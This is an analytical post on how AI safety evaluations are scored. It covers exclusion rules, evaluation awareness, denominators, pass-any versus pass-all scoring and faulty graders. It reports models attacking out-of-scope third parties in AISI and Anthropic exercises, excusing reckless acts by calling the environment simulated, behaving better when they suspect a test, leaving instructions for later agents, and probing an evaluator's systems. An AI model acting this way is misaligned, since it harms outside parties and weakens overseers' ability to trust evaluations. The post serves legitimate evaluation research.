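GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model usually ran out of context before the end. Newer models also didn't always attack less often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already shown that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models.

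Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better here, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still often continued the attack in the incident replays. They seem far less likely to start such an attack than to continue one already under way. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, the same two models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, though Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst, but how much later models improved depends heavily on the test.

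They also explain the improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The best evidence for this is an experiment from Anthropic's September assessment. Researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it with more tasks about respecting limits. They scored biased reasoning in 60 simulated runs per version, from 1 (best) to 10. The median was 6 for the starting checkpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with the extra tasks.

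AISI's researchers can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiment, because its scores also come from simulations and the extra training tasks could have made the model better at recognising tests.

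A rough calculation shows how often Opus 5 would have to suspect a test for suspicion to explain the whole improvement. Suppose it has the same disposition as Mythos 5 and would attack in 60% of runs, except that it never attacks when it suspects a test. If suspicion arose only in runs that would otherwise have led to an attack, it would have to arise in at least 59% of all runs to bring the rate down to 1%. If suspicion were unrelated to whether the model would otherwise attack, it would have to arise in about 98% of runs.

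The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures from a different set of tests. A judge with access to the models' internal activity found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. If awareness was about as common in AISI's scenarios, it couldn't explain the whole improvement, though it may have been much more common there. I think training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

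The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic's latest system card (the safety document published with a model) gives little idea of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Comparing attack rates in runs with and without signs of suspicion would be a useful start. But suspicion may arise mostly in runs where an attack is tempting, so researchers would also need to vary how much a scenario looks like a test.

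### When the model is right about the simulation

A model in a simulated test may suspect that someone is testing its alignment, or that the websites and people are fake. In a replication of an incident, both suspicions are correct, and they distort the results in opposite directions. The first may make the model behave better than it would in real use, while the second may make it behave worse, because an attack seems harmless.

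Simulated replications have a serious weakness as a test of the honest-mistake excuse, because a model that attacks only when its surroundings are fake could produce the same results as one that claims they are fake whenever that is convenient. In all of the harmful runs in Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model regarded something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

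Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation, mainly because models also reach this conclusion when it is false. This happened in the incidents, and OpenAI has reported that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by noting that a website was simulated. It was right about those websites, but Anthropic suspects that so much training in artificial environments may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

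The objection to counting these attacks in full is that an attack on a fake company harms nobody, and a model that can reliably recognise fakes might never attack a real one. Such a model could look dangerous because it is good at seeing through tests. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate might be a poor guide to its behaviour on the real internet. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own simulations: if there are signs that the environment is fake, the model's conclusion that it is fake is justified and less concerning. AISI's researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. They still count its attacks in the broader test as violations, because the task specified which targets were in scope and the simulated third parties it attacked were not among them.

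The recommendation seems right as long as "important evidence" doesn't mean conclusive evidence. Even a low error rate matters when the consequences are serious. If a model mistook a real target for a fake in 1% of runs where an attack was tempting, and attacked in a third of those, it would attack a real target about once in 300 such runs. But an attack on an obvious fake should count for less than an attack in a convincing environment.

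One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the model's reason for suspecting a simulation would also have applied in the real world. If a model notices that a simulated server's responses are inconsistent about which files exist, it has found a real flaw in the simulation, and its attack is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the dates were in 2026. The dates were correct, so the same argument would have applied to any real website it visited.

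## How attribution rules change what benchmarks say about safety

An evaluator who excuses an agent because a tool broke is judging one run, but applying that excuse as a rule across thousands of benchmark runs can change which agent looks safer. For example, if two agents each attempt the same 1,000 tasks and the tools break in 100 of them, which agent looks safer can depend on whether failures in those 100 tasks count.

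| | Failures with working tools (900 runs) | Failures with broken tools (100 runs) | Failure rate, broken-tool runs excluded | Failure rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 (2%) | 60 (60%) | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Agent B | 27 (3%) | 5 (5%) | 3.0% | 3.2% |

A looks safer than B if the evaluators exclude the runs with broken tools, but A's failure rate is more than twice B's if they keep them.

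The better agent for a customer depends on how often that customer's tools break, so neither total is right for everyone. If tools break in a share $q$ of a customer's runs, A fails at a rate of $0.02 + 0.58q$ and B at a rate of $0.03 + 0.02q$. These rates are equal when $q$ is 1/56, or about 1.8%. A customer whose tools break less often than that should choose A, and everyone else should choose B.

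Excluding the broken-tool runs also discards the clearest evidence in the data, a difference of 60 failures against 5 that is unlikely to be chance. The remaining difference, 18 against 27, could easily be chance.

### When evaluators can leave runs out

Evaluators can reasonably exclude a run if no agent could have done anything about the fault. They can also exclude it if the agent had no part in the fault and they only want to know how it performs with working tools. They should choose the exclusion rule before they see which agents it favours, and apply it to successes as well as failures.

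In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used a language model to help read the logs. They found that data leakage in one harness had invalidated its results on an airline benchmark, so they dropped everything from that harness, whichever model it had favoured. Because the harness caused the leak, the exclusion didn't hide any misconduct by a model.

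The same rule is misleading when the agent's own conduct causes the fault. Suppose a third agent, C, fails 2% of runs with working tools, as A does. But C sends so many requests that it crashes a tool in 300 of 1,000 runs, and it fails half of those. Its failure rate across all 1,000 runs is 16.4%. Excluding the crashed runs lowers the rate to 2.0% and ties C with A for first place. The more often C crashes its tools, the more of its failures the rule removes. A rule that dropped every run with an unreachable target would also have dropped the Opus 4.6 checkpoint's run, although the model itself had made the target unreachable.

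A fault that the agent didn't cause can still produce the most informative run in a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model persistently looked for a way round, eventually running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Someone measuring hacking skill should discard this run, because failing an impossible task shows nothing about skill, but someone measuring safety should keep it because it shows how the model behaved when it couldn't solve the task.

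Many failures have two causes, and an exclusion rule has to attribute each failure to one of them. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a failure to the task whenever the agent couldn't have discovered a requirement from the prompt, the files or ordinary knowledge of the field, even if the agent's work was also wrong for other reasons. It attributes a failure to the agent if the agent ran out of time because its strategy was inefficient.

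This rule is sensible for finding tasks to repair but poor for scoring agents. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, of which 30 have a hidden requirement, and in 20 of those 30 it also made a mistake that would have failed a sound version of the task. Under the rubric, all 30 are excluded and the agent is left with 70 failures. With sound tasks, it would have had 90.

### Nineteen actions or ten runs

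The number people quote for an incident depends on what they count. AISI ran its July exercise 122 times with seven models, and its figures can be summarized in at least five different ways.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs, all models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Runs, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Runs, the other five models | 0 of 44 |

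Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the 19 actions. This count gives some idea of how much the agents did, but it isn't a rate, and AISI explains that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The 8% rate depends on the mix of models tested. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%, even with no change in any model's behavior.

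The 21% is the most useful figure for judging Mythos 5, but its confidence interval of 11% to 35% is too narrow. The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because 44 clean runs across all five are compatible with a true combined rate of up to about 7%.

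The choice of denominator can make an even larger difference. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations, or one in 23,500. After widening the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it had seven, or one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the wider search included transcripts in which an attack was never likely. A security company would want the rate among runs where a model is told to attack and has an open network, which neither figure provides.

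Evaluators also have to decide how far an agent must go before its run counts as a failure. In the 100 simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, models typically moved through five stages, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All eight models often reached the first stage, which has no effect on anyone. Seven sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six sometimes tried to deliver one. GPT-5.5 is among the seven but not the six, so whether it counts as attacking third parties depends on which stage evaluators choose as the threshold.

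### Success in any try or in every try

Repeated runs raise another choice. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and its tries are independent, the chances that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries and that it succeeds every time are

$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{all}) = p^k$$

These scores can give opposite impressions of the same agent. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had "completed both our cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for testing attacks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model solved one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. The table shows what these results imply for three attempts, based on every possible group of three among the ten.

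| Range | Solved | At least once in three tries | Every time in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 71% | 1% |

"Completed" is a fair word for describing what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. A company that wanted to rely on the model to test its own defences would care more about the last column.

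For harmful behaviour, the strict score is nearly always the right one, since one bad run is enough to hurt somebody. Agent A has a 44% chance of no failures in ten independent runs, and B has a 72% chance. An average doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always handles half of the tasks safely and one that handles every task safely half of the time both score 50% on average. Over five tries per task, the first is safe every time on 50% of the tasks and the second on 3%. The first is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

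Evaluators can also end up with a pass-any score by accident if they suspect a technical glitch whenever an agent fails, rerun only the failures, and keep the better result. An agent that fails 30% of the time will then appear to fail 9% of the time. A glitch that justifies repeating a failed run also justifies repeating a successful one.

### How the test items got there

Some runs may have been dropped from a benchmark before it was published. The diagnosis part of ReplayRCA contains only failed runs that Canale and Soulis selected, so it can't show how often agents fail.

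The original attempts give a rough idea of the failure rate, but even there it depends on the rules for counting failures. Excluding infrastructure errors and an agent that Canale and Soulis abandoned, there were 787 attempts. Of these, 124 ended in a clean failure and 31 hit the step limit. In 26 of those 31, the agent had already completed the task. The failure rate is 16% if those 26 count as successes, and 20% if every run that hit the limit counts as a failure.

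ReplayRCA reasonably excludes runs that hit the limit, because its models may replace only one action, and that can't fix inefficiency. Keeping only failures that recur also suits its purpose, but this rule removed 46 of the 124 clean failures because the agent succeeded in both further attempts. A safety benchmark built the same way would leave out occasional failures, which can be the worst ones.

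A benchmark's choice of tasks can also be mistaken for a finding about agents. ActBench is a set of 24,000 agent runs that tests whether malicious instructions, hidden in something the agent reads, lead it to act unsafely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at where the instructions came from in 9,199 successful attacks. In 84.9% of them, the instructions came from a service's response, and in the rest from local sources such as files. But 225 of the 266 task pairs that the researchers could label, or 84.6%, were set up to deliver the instructions through a service's response, so the high share among successful attacks does not by itself show that this channel is the most dangerous.

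After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the odds of an attack succeeding were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Service responses could therefore be somewhat safer than local files, or they could carry about twice the odds of a successful attack.

Comparing only the runs in which the agent definitely saw the instructions wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would have left out many more local runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify the moment of first exposure in 97% of cases for service responses but in 69% for local sources. The lower figure was 0.7 points below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at outcomes, so they declared that these data couldn't answer the question.

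### Tests that look for trouble

Many safety tests now use an automated auditor, a language model that plays the environment and steers the run towards situations where misconduct is tempting. This is a good way to find rare behaviour, but it raises the rate of misconduct. In the exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 acted as the auditor, and every run started with a summary of earlier failed attempts to solve the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of these runs. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of runs. The simulated rate is almost three times as high, even though it counts only the most serious stage.

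The exercises differed in other ways, so the auditor may not explain the whole gap. The chance that Mythos 5 will attack a stranger during a security test is 60% multiplied by the share of real tests that reach such a situation, not 60% itself. If that share were one in 1,000, the chance would be 0.06%. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share.

Comparisons between models are safer, but an auditor can also affect rankings. These scenarios resemble an incident that Mythos 5 caused, so they test a weakness it is known to have, while another model's worst weakness may be one they don't test. A fairer ranking would use scenarios from several models' incidents.

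### Faulty tasks and graders

The rules discussed so far apply to correctly graded runs, but audits since 2025 show that many agent runs have the wrong grade.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on common benchmark defects, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The researchers checked whether an agent could complete a task if and only if it had the skill under test, and whether the grader passed a run if and only if the agent had completed the task. Seven benchmarks fell short on the first requirement, seven fell short on the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

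In τ-bench's airline section, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The tasks the idle agent passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the grader checked only that the database had stayed the same. An idle agent also never breaks a rule, so a safety benchmark that counted only violations would put it at the top.

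AssistantBench, which tests web research, makes the opposite error by scoring caution as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues found that its instructions are not to guess, and that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers because they weren't sure enough of them.

Later audits have found defects in many more benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that graders had failed. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by giving them answers of known quality. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a revision of a well-known coding benchmark.

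| Benchmark | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | 15.3% of the failing grades were wrong | *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one | *Veritas* |
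| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a correct fix with a piece missing | *Veritas* |
| MCP-Atlas | 72 of 500 tasks can get different grades for identical answers | *Veritas* |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 480 of 731 tasks needed repair or removal | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |

These percentages measure different things. The 15.3% is a share of actual grades, with a confidence interval of 10% to 22%. About two-thirds of the errors came from graders that rejected acceptable work, and the rest came from broken tasks. The *Veritas* figures are shares of tasks in which someone looking for a mistake could trigger one. Such a defect may never have affected a real run.

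*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) draws this distinction carefully. It describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool falsely reports that it has updated a record and the grader accepts the report as evidence, so the tool fault can make a run look better than it was. It also describes a defect in a telecoms tool that could have changed grades but didn't, because none of the reference solutions triggers it.

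Defective tasks distort the results of good agents most. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. An agent that fails half of the sound tasks will fail 52.5% of the benchmark, and less than a tenth of its failures will come from the impossible tasks. An agent that fails 2% of the sound tasks will fail 6.9% of the benchmark, and nearly three-quarters of its failures will come from the impossible tasks. As agents improve, an unexplained failure is more likely to be due to a broken task, and developers will more often be right to blame the task. A real policy failure could then easily be overlooked.

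Auditing only failed runs creates a selection bias, because correcting wrong failing grades can only raise scores. It misses wrong passing grades, which are usually worse for safety, and it also misses some defects in the tasks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a judge model read the failed runs of four agent set-ups, attributed each failure to the model or the task, and flagged 54 tasks. A separate check compared the instructions with the tests and reference solutions, without running anything, and flagged 161. Only 15 tasks were on both lists, so reading failures alone would have missed almost three-quarters of the 200 suspect tasks.

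### Who gains from which verdict

Nearly everyone who assigns blame for a failure has something to gain from the answer. Developers sell the model, so they benefit when the blame falls on the network, the prompt or the test. Anthropic's first assessment of its own incidents leaned toward this kind of explanation. When Axios asked about the AISI incident, the company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, which draws attention to the testing.

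But a developer that supports pacing AI development can also gain from alarming results. Anthropic later withdrew the more comfortable verdict, and it cites the difficulty of building representative alignment tests as one reason it supports pacing.

Evaluators often built the environment in which things went wrong, so blaming the model spares them some embarrassment, and a dramatic finding shows that their work matters. AISI nevertheless admitted that its design choices and configurations had partly enabled the behaviour. Admissions like this one, and Anthropic's about its model, deserve more weight than claims that suit whoever makes them.

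After an accident, a customer who wrote a careless instruction or granted too many permissions will prefer to blame the model, especially if they have to pay for the damage. Before buying, the same customer would be better off with a benchmark that includes careless instructions and broken tools, because the agent will have to deal with both.

Benchmark makers have an interest too, since their results lose value if people think the tasks are broken. Publishing a list of defects is easier once a repaired version is ready, as with *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

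An outside reviewer helps, and METR is due to examine both the Anthropic and the AISI incidents. But reviewers depend on the organisations they review for transcripts and access to staff. If everyone agrees on the attribution rule before the results come in, it is harder for anyone to reinterpret it to suit those results.

### What to report and what it costs

Some of the most useful practices take almost no effort. Evaluators can publish failure rates with and without excluded runs, along with the number of exclusions for each agent and the reasons for them. Readers would then see that agent C had 300 runs excluded and the others 100. Evaluators can also give the counts by action, run and model, and state the number of tries behind each score. For claims based on replay, they can add the replay certificate that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose.

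It is also cheap to check a benchmark by running an agent that does nothing and a program that is given the answers. Canale and Soulis did this on 720 generated tasks before paying for any model runs. The program passed every task and the idle agent failed every one. The same check would have exposed τ-bench's problem immediately.

Adoption has been slow, though. Zhu and colleagues list 13 reporting practices, including measures of statistical significance and simple baselines for comparison. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed followed all 13, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. Newer projects have begun to apply the checklist to themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, reports how much its results vary between runs and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

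Repeating runs makes an evaluation more expensive. The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, so running everything five times would have cost about $200,000. Long runs like those in the cyber incidents presumably cost far more. Evaluators can save money by creating rare conditions deliberately. If tools break in 10% of runs, evaluators need 1,000 ordinary runs to see 100 with broken tools, but only 100 if they break the tools themselves. They can then publish separate failure rates for runs with working and broken tools, and customers can combine these using their own estimate of how often tools break.

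Reading what the agents did may take the most work. Kapoor and colleagues generated 2.5 billion tokens of logs and, even with a language model's help, analysed only four of the nine benchmarks. The logs showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card, which an accuracy score doesn't show. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results. It says this slows its work, and it worries that pressure to publish quickly could make proper checking difficult.

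Benchmarks also need upkeep. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) proposes automated audits before release, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues for continuous maintenance afterwards. Its repair rules replace a resource limit that causes failures with one at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need, so that a correct solution doesn't fail for lack of memory or time. But scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable, so evaluators have to rerun older models on the new version, which they can't do once a developer has withdrawn those models.
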